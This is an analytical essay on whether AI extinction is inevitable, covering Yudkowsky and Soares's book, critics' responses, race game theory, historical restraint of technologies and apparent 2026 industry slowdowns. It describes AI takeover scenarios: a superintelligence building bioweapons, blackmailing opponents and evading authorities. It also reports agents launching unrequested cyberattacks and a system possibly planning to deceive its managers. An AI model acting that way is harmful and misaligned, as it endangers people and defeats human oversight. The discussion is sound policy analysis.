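In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, Soares argues that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop superintelligence. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of a book Soares co-wrote, reports that the book would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful 2024 GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI, without international monitoring. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of GPUs. Soares and his co-author would accept governments bombing data centers if nothing else would enforce the ban.

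People who thought that nothing could help would hardly specify a number of chips. But critics can reply that the book's remedy is impossible in practice. According to Asterisk, more mainstream AI safety organizations think that nobody can implement the policies it proposes and that they would wreck the world economy. The authors also don't think milder measures would do much good. As Mowshowitz explains their position, if politically acceptable measures hardly change the outcome, it is better to gamble on persuading people to do what would work. On this view, whether doom is preventable depends almost entirely on whether governments could adopt and enforce one very demanding policy.

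Yudkowsky and Soares seem to think that people could still avoid doom. *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas's ethics-education program Ethics Unwrapped, takes their closing chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", to express the hope that people can delay superintelligence everywhere until they know how to make it safe. Its writers aren't sure that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about extinction, but say they are less optimistic about achieving such a delay than the two appear to be.

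### What the authors expect

A book written to persuade may sound more hopeful than its authors feel. Yudkowsky has put the odds of doom at 99.5%. Soares told a journalist that his were "above 95 percent", and objected even to the word "risk". He said that people in a car speeding toward a cliff shout at the driver to stop rather than discuss "gravity risk".

The two figures, 99.5% and 95%, are most naturally read as probabilities of death *if* superintelligence is built, because the journalist had just explained the authors' view that a superintelligence would kill everyone and offered the figures as a measure of how sure they are. But a few lines later the journalist described Soares as that sure "we're going to die", without the condition.

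If Soares's 95% is his P(D|B), we can't infer from it how likely he thinks a ban is. If it is his overall P(D), and doom can come only through superintelligence, then he gives people less than a 5% chance of not building it. His comparison with the car fits either reading, but it makes little sense if he thinks the car can't be stopped.

Figures like these are easy to misquote. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a discussion of why Yudkowsky dislikes the number, considers replacing it with a more precise one, the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. One participant objected that somebody would quote the answer and somebody else would mistake it for a forecast of where the world is heading. He pointed out that, for some people, the two numbers are extremely different.

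The authors' overall forecast is easier to judge from whether they and their institute expect the condition in their warning to be met. MIRI says it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. If that forecast takes everything into account, including a possible ban, then MIRI would also be moderately surprised if a ban held for twenty years, since a successful ban would keep such AI two decades away. But the statement could instead describe how fast the technology would advance without interference, in which case it is little evidence about whether a ban would hold.

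*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The journalist Steven Levy wrote in Wired that "would" should be "will", because even the authors don't believe the world will do what is needed to stop it. Levy could be right about what they expect without showing that they think the necessary measures are impossible.

One piece of evidence does bear on impossibility. As Lawfare recalls, Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that survival was "unattainable", and his pessimism has stayed stable since. The remark comes from "Death with Dignity", an essay about how to behave if humanity is going to lose. Taken literally, "unattainable" means that people can't survive, not just that they won't, so doom is inevitable. Critics who attribute this belief to Yudkowsky haven't made it up, but they should cite the essay rather than the book, which calls for something that would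 be a waste of time if survival were unattainable.

He may have changed his mind, or he may always have meant "unattainable" loosely, as people do when they call a lost election unwinnable. He may also think that a treaty has a very small chance, but enough of one to justify writing a book. If so, he expects doom almost as firmly as he did in 2022 but doesn't regard it as inevitable.

### The argument over Zach Robinson's thread

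Zach Robinson wrote a social media thread about the book the week it came out. Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. He said he was grateful to the authors for bringing AI safety into the mainstream, but wrote, "I think they're wrong about doom being inevitable." He added that presenting doom as a foregone conclusion doesn't help solve the problem.

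The thread set off an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI discuss it. One commenter said the book doesn't call doom inevitable and goes out of its way about four times to say the opposite, and could explain Robinson's mistake only by supposing he hadn't read it. Another agreed but added that the book does call doom practically inevitable *if* anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. This commenter read Robinson as denying that claim, since he thinks it uncertain, and less likely than not, that everyone dies even if companies rush ahead with today's methods.

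Others asked why Robinson didn't say so if that was what he meant. He could have written that doom isn't inevitable even if somebody builds superintelligence, but he said that the authors were wrong about doom without adding that condition. One commenter suspected a trick to make readers who don't know the book think its message is hopeless, while letting Robinson retreat to the narrower claim if challenged, but allowed that he might just have been careless with words.

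His arguments suggest that he had both claims in mind and didn't separate them. He complains that if we are certain AI will kill us, we round all its potential benefits down to zero. This is an objection to the conditional claim, because anyone who thinks superintelligence would be fatal if built will see no benefit in building it, even if stopping would be easy. But his remark about foregone conclusions only makes sense as an objection to inevitability, since a conditional warning allows that doom might not happen.

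Robinson also cites 2022 estimates from superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting events) and AI researchers, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at around 0.4% to 3%. These forecasts are unconditional, so they don't directly contradict the book. Someone who puts P(D|B) at 0.95 and P(B) at 0.03 gets 2.85%, which is within that range. To use the estimates against the book's conditional claim, Robinson would have to add that the forecasters thought superintelligence reasonably likely this century. If they put it at 50%, for example, an overall risk of 3% implies at most a 6% chance of catastrophe given superintelligence, which is far below what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

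A further reply defended Robinson in part. The commenter said that people who know Yudkowsky and Soares get the impression from the book that their estimates of doom are still extremely high, and that it is sometimes right to respond to what authors believe even when it isn't quite what they wrote, "although not really in this case". This seems correct. A reviewer may say that Yudkowsky and Soares privately expect us to lose, but Robinson was commenting on the book, and a reader who bought it on his description would find them arguing for a treaty.

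A good way to tell whether people really disagree is to have them stop using the word they are arguing over. Without the word "inevitable", Robinson and the book's defenders can ask whether the book describes anything people could do to avoid extinction, and it plainly does. But they would still disagree about how likely everyone is to die if a company builds superintelligence with today's methods. The authors would say it is almost certain, and Robinson, if the second commenter read him correctly, would say it is less likely than not.

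### How strong is the conditional?

Many of the book's reviewers, whose reactions Mowshowitz collects, disagreed with how confident it is. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, finds the central claims overconfident. The blogger Nostream puts the risk at 10 to 20%, and Marcus thinks a superintelligence might well defeat humanity but wouldn't be sure to. Mowshowitz also thinks the authors are overconfident, though he says their case for not building superintelligence doesn't depend on that confidence.

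One of Marcus's objections is that the book's story of an AI takeover is very unlikely because it requires the AI to succeed at one improbable thing after another. The AI has to build biological weapons, blackmail whoever gets in its way, and escape the notice of the authorities. Mowshowitz replies that the story is only one of many possible routes, and that a superintelligence would plan for failures and keep other options open.

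Suppose an AI has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five things. Its overall chance is about 3% (0.5⁵) if it needs all five, but about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵) if any one of them is enough. Marcus and the authors could therefore agree on how hard each one is and still reach very different estimates of the AI's overall chance.

The most important question is whether the AI would survive a failed attempt. Marcus expects people to notice the attack, unite and fight back, so one failure might be enough to stop the AI. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would shut down the server farms at the first sign of trouble, even without an AI working to prevent it. Neither side has an example of a superintelligence trying and failing, so both rely on judgments about institutions and about how much extra intelligence would help.

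Others accept the claim about today's methods but doubt that it will still apply when superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz reports that one reviewer, Buck, likes the book's case for the danger but expects important changes before then, which may alter whether everyone would probably die. A participant in the discussion of p(doom) similarly objected that developers will use the techniques of their own time, so a probability that assumes present techniques may greatly overestimate the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares leave room for such changes but don't expect them soon or by default.

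Harms, a researcher at MIRI, says the thesis doesn't include the authors' high confidence in it. Replying to a review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, he grants that the authors are very pessimistic, but holds that the book argues for the conditional itself and not for being more than 90% sure of it. This distinction is fair, since a historian can argue that a king was murdered without arguing that we should be 95% certain of it. But it is a weaker defense than it may seem, because readers will take a flat "everyone dies" to mean that the authors are very confident, and a reader who thinks the real figure is 40% will reasonably say that the book is wrong. Raymond Arnold, who defends the book in *The title is reasonable*, says it would be great if someone who earnestly believes that everyone *probably* dies, but that it's hard to know, argued for that in public.

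People can reject the authors' confidence and still accept their advice. A commenter on Robinson's thread shared his uncertainty about the conditional but still found his conclusions wild. The commenter argued that people could wait and have the benefits of superintelligence later at a much lower risk, so the choice isn't between now and never. Somebody else answered that a worldwide system for controlling chips could itself help create a permanent dictator. Neither argument depends on whether the authors think doom is inevitable.

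Critics sometimes use "doomer" to describe more than a belief about probability. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned against "doomerism". He said he meant the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, but also, more generally, thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". Someone who shows that she has never called doom inevitable has answered only the first criticism. The second is about how she thinks, which her probability estimate doesn't show. An engineer who has measured the cracks in a bridge may be 99% sure that it will collapse, and a cult leader may be just as sure that the world will end. To tell them apart, we would have to look at their reasons and at what would change their minds.

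### How listeners lose the "if"

Robinson is not the only person to have heard a conditional warning as a prophecy. Some of this may be carelessness or hostility, but listeners routinely take speakers to mean more than they say, and usually they are right to. The philosopher Paul Grice called this implied meaning an implicature. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he explained that listeners infer it by assuming that the speaker is trying to cooperate, by saying things that are true and relevant and giving as much information as the listener needs. If someone asks where to buy petrol and you answer "there's a garage round the corner", you imply that the garage is open.

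The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky named the step from "if" to "only if" conditional perfection in "On Invited Inferences" (1971). Their standard example is "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars", which invites you to infer that you won't get the money if you don't mow it. This inference should make a warning sound more hopeful than its literal meaning, so it can't explain why people hear the book's title as a claim that doom is inevitable.

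A better explanation is that people seldom warn the public about conditions they think will never be met, such as the moon falling down. A listener who learns that someone has written a whole book about what happens if superintelligence is built will reasonably conclude that the writer thinks somebody may well build it. That conclusion is correct, but it is a mistake to go from "may well" to "will", and from there to "will, whatever anyone does".

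The title makes these steps easier. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" uses the present tense in both halves, like "if you heat ice, it melts", so it sounds like a law of nature. The word "anyone" also makes the condition look easy to meet. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of building superintelligence, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real companies copy and race each other, so their chances aren't independent, but a listener can see without the calculation that stopping everyone is much harder than stopping one company.

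The "if" in the title also suggests the opposite, that its authors regard the matter as open. By Grice's standard, a speaker who is sure that something will happen should say "when" instead of "if", because "when" is more informative. It would be odd to say "if the sun rises tomorrow, I'll go for a run." The "would" in the subtitle is even stronger evidence, since English speakers use it for situations they are treating as hypothetical. Levy corrects "would" to "will", which amounts to accusing them of implying more hope than they have.

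The accusation is only partly fair. "If" implies that the matter isn't settled, but it doesn't imply that the two outcomes are equally likely. A mother whose son has touched the stove every day this week may still say "if you touch it, you'll burn yourself". She expects him to touch it again, but she'd be foolish to say "when", because she wants to influence what he does. "If" would be misleading only from a speaker who thought nothing could stop him.

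Grice noticed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. For example, "there's a garage round the corner, but it's closed" cancels the suggestion that the garage is open. An author can also say "if anyone builds it, everyone dies, and people can still decide not to build it." If the commenter on Robinson's thread counted correctly, Yudkowsky and Soares cancel the suggestion of inevitability about four times in their book. Anyone who has read it has little excuse for missing this. But David Karsten, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, points out that most conversations about the book, as about any book, will be with people who haven't read it.

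People who see only the six-word title will interpret it through what they already believe about AI. Someone who thinks governments could stop the companies will read it as a conditional warning, but someone who thinks nobody can stop them will add that premise without noticing and take the title to mean that everyone is going to die.

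## The claim that advanced AI cannot be stopped

Anyone who adds "and nobody can stop them" to a conditional warning gets a short argument with two premises:

- The "unstoppable" premise: people will build superintelligence whatever anyone does.
- The "lethal" premise: if people build superintelligence, doom follows.

The claims that advanced AI cannot be stopped and that it is lethal together make doom inevitable, but only if "lethal" means that doom follows whatever anyone does about safety, not just by default.

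Supporters of a ban reject the claim that advanced AI is unstoppable. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) argues that people can prevent superintelligence, and must, because it would ruin them. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he expects people to lose control of it, but he thinks even an obedient superintelligence would eventually be fatal. Once machines did every job better than people, a government would no longer need its citizens' work. The citizens couldn't strike, and AI surveillance would keep them from rebelling. The government might pay them welfare for a while, but it would have no reason to continue.

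Developers who call advanced AI inevitable reject the premise that it will be lethal. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". But he thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

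Amodei disputes a common argument for the "lethal" premise. According to that argument, training an AI on many kinds of task will teach it to seek power, since power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei replies that its proponents treat a vague argument about incentives as proof. They assume that an AI single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. Some of those motives could be dangerous, so he still regards AI with destructive goals as a real risk, but he denies that it is inevitable or that anyone can show from first principles that it is probable.

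Borretti and Amodei both believe that people can avoid doom, but each would have to give up that belief if he accepted the other's main claim. People who tell a supporter of a ban that nobody can stop AI usually want to make her more realistic. But if she accepts their claim and keeps her other beliefs, she will conclude that everyone is going to die.

Hardly anyone seems to defend both premises. Yudkowsky's remark in 2022 that survival was "unattainable" comes close, if he meant it literally. Borretti thinks many people working on AI safety take superintelligence for granted and then assume that some narrow path to a good future must exist, because the alternative is certain death. He grants that this is probably rational for someone who has no other choice. An unbearable conclusion is a good reason to recheck the premises, but it isn't evidence that either is false.

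### Why nobody might be able to stop it

In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible". According to Garrison Lovely's Guardian article *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), Altman was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb. As a general law the remark is false, because many things are possible that nobody has ever done. A more careful version is that people will build a technology if it is possible, hugely valuable, and within reach of several rivals who don't trust each other.

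Amodei argues that advanced AI cannot be stopped. He thinks it could earn trillions of dollars a year and has enormous military value. He also says the method for building it is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. If one company held back, he argues, others would build it nearly as fast, and authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. He doesn't see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop when nobody could enforce an agreement. He adds that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest measures, such as restrictions on chip exports.

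Falling costs would make a ban harder to maintain. If a dangerous system costs $10 billion to train today, and the cost halves every year as chips and methods improve, it will cost about $10 million after ten years, which many companies and universities could afford. Inspectors who once monitored a handful of giant data centers would then have to monitor thousands of small ones. Governments could slow the fall in costs by also restricting chip production and research, but the ban would affect far more people.

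The best-known argument that advanced AI cannot be stopped is that as long as one company or country is committed to racing, the others feel they have to keep going. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways such a race can end. The racers may stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to. One of them may win and prevent the others from catching up. They may wreck each other's ability to race, probably through a war. Or they may all keep going until they reach superintelligence at about the same time.

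Keep The Future Human is deeply pessimistic about the present course, but the first item on its list is people stopping the race. The argument shows why no company or country can end the race by dropping out alone, but not that they couldn't end it together. Companies would need government intervention to do that, and countries would need unprecedented cooperation.

Whether governments would want to end the race depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose two governments can each race to build it or hold back. Each values winning at +10, losing to the other at −10, the death of everyone at −90 and the present situation at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows the average result one government can expect if superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and if it has a 20% chance.

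| This government's choice | 5% danger, rival holds back | 5% danger, rival races | 20% danger, rival holds back | 20% danger, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |
| Race | +5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |

At 5%, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is the famous prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it still does better to race against a rival that races, but if the rival holds back, it prefers to hold back too. Neither government then has any reason to cheat on an agreement, so long as each can trust the other to keep it. In general, if W is the value of winning and L is the loss from extinction, racing against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction p is small enough:

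$$p < \frac{W}{W+L}$$

With the numbers above, the limit is 10%. (The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that a race makes superintelligence no more dangerous. If rushing made both sides careless, racing would look worse still.)

The two premises are therefore in tension. Fear of losing the race is a large part of the case for the "unstoppable" premise, but a government that believed the "lethal" premise would see little to gain from winning. Borretti similarly argues that if people in the West can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and that neither side wants to destroy itself. Arguing that doom is inevitable requires assuming both that superintelligence is lethal and that the people racing to build it won't believe so in time.

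The claim could well be true. In the example, a government that puts the danger at 5% will race whatever happens. Its rival may put the danger at 20% and much prefer that nobody raced, but it will race too.

In a statement that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its work a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the front than to leave that position to others. This claim is also conditional, and it gives no reason to build AI if people could stop it from coming.

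Companies that join the race because it would continue without them also help to keep it going. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence, encourages others to do the same. The company can reply that one more competitor makes little difference when several others would continue anyway. But those competitors can all say the same, and together they make up the whole race.

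### Technologies that people have held back

Lovely answers Altman with cases where people restrained a valuable technology. One case began in the 1970s, when biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Fearing new risks, they stopped some of the experiments in 1974, and within about two years the US government issued safety rules that allowed the work to continue. Drug companies now use the technique to make insulin. The biologists delayed the technology slightly and permanently changed how people use it, but they never meant to prevent it.

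The ban on cloning people has held. Lovely wrote in 2025 that human cloning had been technically possible for over a decade and that nobody had done it. The related taboo against editing the genes of future children has already failed once. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Although he went to prison, the girls had already been born. His punishment may have deterred others, but nobody could deter anyone in this way after the first lethal superintelligence.

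Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, because they offer military power as well as danger. Lovely writes that many analysts in the 1960s and 70s feared that every country able to build them would. Instead, governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen programs that existed, and he gives much of the credit to deliberate diplomacy such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The world now has less than 20% as many nuclear weapons as in 1986. He also quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who isn't sure when, or even whether, anyone would have built an atomic bomb if the United States hadn't built one during the Second World War.

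Zelikow's doubt cannot be tested. The United States did build the bomb and use it, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. That is a fairly good result for arms control, because about three-quarters of the programs came to nothing. For superintelligence, the same result would be a complete failure if the "lethal" premise is true, because one successful program would be enough to kill everyone.

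Critics of these comparisons also point to the size of the reward. A government that forbids cloning gives up very little, whereas Amodei thinks AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilization will struggle to restrain it at all. Borretti replies that modern societies already refuse valuable things out of caution, and gives nuclear power as an example. He exaggerates when he calls it effectively illegal everywhere, since hundreds of reactors are running, but fear has held it back. But a country that closes its reactors can burn gas instead, and it needn't worry that a rival will use nuclear power to dominate it. The rejection of nuclear power therefore shows that fear can outweigh profit, but it is weak evidence that fear can outweigh military rivalry.

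Borretti's better argument is that AI development is too centralized to be inevitable. He says it would have been much easier to argue that nuclear weapons were bound to spread everywhere when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them. Even North Korea managed to build one. By contrast, he counts only the United States and China in the AI race, and says that two companies in the same city effectively lead it. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance a little further, and the few people who know how to do it keep moving from one company to another.

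A ban would be easier to enforce because very few suppliers make the specialized chips needed to train advanced general systems. Training one takes enormous numbers of these chips and, as Lovely points out, can't be done on a laptop. Governments could require cloud-computing companies to halt any large training run that broke the rules, and could set the size threshold so that the rules affected only developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run.

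This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could enforce a ban today, but a weaker one to the worry about falling costs. If costs halved every year, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $100,000 in ten years. A fixed spending limit would soon miss dangerous systems, and one that fell with costs would soon cover many ordinary users.

### Preventing, delaying and steering

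Someone who calls AI inevitable may mean that people can't prevent it forever, can't delay it, or can't influence what it is like when it comes. These claims need very different evidence. Lovely admits that nobody can rule out that humanity will eventually build human-level AI if it survives for many thousands of years. He disagrees with people who say that it is coming soon and that resistance is pointless.

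Borretti suggests adding a time frame to the word "inevitable". An event is "n-inevitable" if nobody can prevent it from happening within n years, so one person might call superintelligence 10-inevitable and another 500-inevitable. Without a number, "inevitable" covers the whole future, in which almost anything will happen at some point. People can then move from "it will happen eventually" to "we may as well do it now". He compares this to reasoning that since I will die someday, I might as well die today.

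Suppose that strict controls reduced the chance of anyone building superintelligence to 1% a year. The chance that somebody would build it would be 63% within a century and over 99% within five centuries, so it would be practically certain eventually, but the average wait would be 100 years. Without controls, the chance might be 20% a year and the average wait only five years. Calling superintelligence inevitable in both cases is right in a sense, but it leaves out the 95-year difference in the average wait. As Lovely says, it really matters whether the wait is five, 20 or 100 years.

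A delay gives people more years to live, and it may also make the "lethal" premise false. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to methods and understanding like today's. If nobody can prevent superintelligence forever, but people can put it off until they understand it much better, their claim doesn't make doom inevitable. The conclusion follows only if superintelligence will arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe, whatever people do to slow the one or speed up the other. This is much harder to establish than "somebody will build it someday". (Borretti would take less comfort from this, since he thinks that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would leave people powerless.)

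Amodei mainly hopes that people can steer AI. In the sequel to his pacing essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. Even in January, when he called the technology inevitable, he allowed for a little delay. He proposed denying authoritarian countries the chips they need, which would slow them down by a few years. Democratic countries could then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. So by "inevitable" he meant that powerful AI would come, but that people could still affect its timing somewhat and its outcome greatly.

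### The slowdowns of 2026

The AI companies had made no formal agreement to slow down, but by August 2026 the race seemed to have slowed a little by itself. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared this to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make AI more capable. Amodei had become worried that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. He was also convinced by an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that each leading company let independent evaluators work inside it, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic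 governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only eight months earlier, he had written that nobody could substantially slow the technology. He may have changed his mind, or he may not regard the "extra year or two" he now hoped for as substantial. His explanation of why he didn't support a pause in 2023 suggests that he never thought impossibility was the only objection. He says the systems of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, so slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection is that a pause would have been useless, and he could hold it while believing that companies could have managed one.

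The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, all expressed support for the proposal. Governments were less supportive. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep America dominant. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wanted to combine the slowdown with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

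These refusals make a slowdown less likely, but they are poor evidence that it is impossible. Alberto describes Trump and Xi Jinping as each holding a key to the solution, which implies that they could help bring about a slowdown if they chose to. A president may also change his mind or leave office. In November Amodei welcomed an agreement between the White House and China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not slow AI development, but the agreement shows that the two governments can agree on something about AI.

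The companies did hold back some of their own work. OpenAI paused training of its latest model for a little over two weeks before releasing it. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls this a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

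These pauses would refute the "unstoppable" premise if it meant that competition never lets a company slow down. But a pause at one company doesn't stop the field, and it may not even slow that company much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. The delay applied to one training run while the company's other research continued.

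Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. He thinks that if the company kept the promise while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On Lifland's figures, that would delay the automation of research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty. They suggest that a rule applied to every new model can cause more delay than a longer interruption to a single training run.

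In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds all this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour when he ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day promise, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Häggström is angry with Amodei because he thinks Amodei could stop and won't.

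Companies would find it much harder to achieve longer delays alone. If America's lead over China is 6 to 12 months, an American slowdown can last about that long before China catches up, or somewhat longer if chip controls slow China too. Lifland believes that people need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, so he thinks they probably need an international agreement. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Under his plan, governments would find out whether advanced AI can be stopped by trying to stop it, which nobody has yet done.

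Any such agreement depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original date of Anthropic's training run or will see the new one. Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors in October, in the documents for its stock-market listing. Because a false statement to investors carries legal risks, the article argues that Anthropic did postpone something, but it notes that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI, for its part, complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

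Amodei's inside evaluators are one possible remedy, and OpenAI has suggested a common measure of how capable a model is. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that perplexity could help companies coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. If the model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model scores lower. In symbols, for a text of N words to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N,

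$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Companies could agree not to go below a certain score until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. They would have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data, because a model that has memorized a text predicts it very well. Someone would also have to check that they reported their best models, because nobody could tell from the reported scores alone whether a company had gone past the limit.

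At the end of November, Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. This is a good way to separate the two objections, since such a pause would remove the worry that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. If Amodei would support it, his only remaining objection is feasibility. If he would still oppose it because of AI's benefits, his judgment that a pause is infeasible deserves more suspicion, because people rarely look hard for ways to do what they don't want done. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but one company can keep such a promise without showing that everyone could stop.

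OpenAI made a broader commitment on the same day. Altman now wants limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with companies raising the limits as safety improves. This contrasts sharply with "technology happens because it is possible", although *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes OpenAI as saying it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. OpenAI also said that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. A company that believed AI was unstoppable could still make this promise for itself, expecting someone else to build superintelligence anyway, but asking every leading developer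 to hold back would be pointless if it could make no difference.

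## Whether believing doom is certain is a reason to give up

Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone may decide there is no point in doing anything about it. Ancient philosophers knew a version of this argument about illness, which Cicero describes in *De Fato* (44 BCE, translated by H. Rackham in 1942). If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless.

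Philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who obeyed it would never do anything. By the same reasoning, it would be pointless to look before crossing a road, since either a car will hit you or it won't. Cicero adds that the argument can be made without the word "fate", as long as "you will recover" has always been true or has always been false. So people who don't believe in fate can make the same mistake if they assume there is already a fact about how things will turn out.

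The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the argument. He objected to the words "whether you call a doctor or not". If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he may die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. And if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, and then the call is as much fated as the recovery.

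AI can't cause doom unless people build it, just as Oedipus couldn't be born unless his parents conceived him. Even if doom were fated, it would come about through people's decisions, so it wouldn't follow that it would come whatever they decided.

Carneades, a later philosopher, wasn't satisfied with this reply. He argued that if earlier causes produce every event, then everything is necessary and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. His worry is reasonable, because Chrysippus shows that the doctor makes a difference but not that a patient who is fated to stay at home could have called one. But a patient who is still deciding doesn't know what he is fated to do, so he can't use his fate as a reason to stay at home. The idle argument therefore fails even if everything is fated.

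In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky imagines a researcher warning managers at an AI company that their new system might be planning to deceive them. The managers continue the project, partly because rivals are close behind, and partly because they think that if the predictions of doom are true, nobody can do anything about it anyway. But those predictions are about what happens when companies continue such projects, and these managers decide whether their company does.

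A commenter on LessWrong reaches a similar conclusion with a better argument. The commenter expects that if AI progress speeds up greatly, companies will use their most powerful systems mainly in-house, where the public can't see them, and very few people will have any control over what happens. Worrying about doom makes people miserable, so the commenter concludes that almost nobody should care about it, and finds this freeing. Unlike the idle argument, this one includes a reason why most people's efforts would fail. It also doesn't require doom to be certain, and under it the few people who do have control still have good reason to care. Whether everyone else is that powerless depends on how one person's effort affects a collective outcome, which is a separate question.

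### "Death with Dignity"

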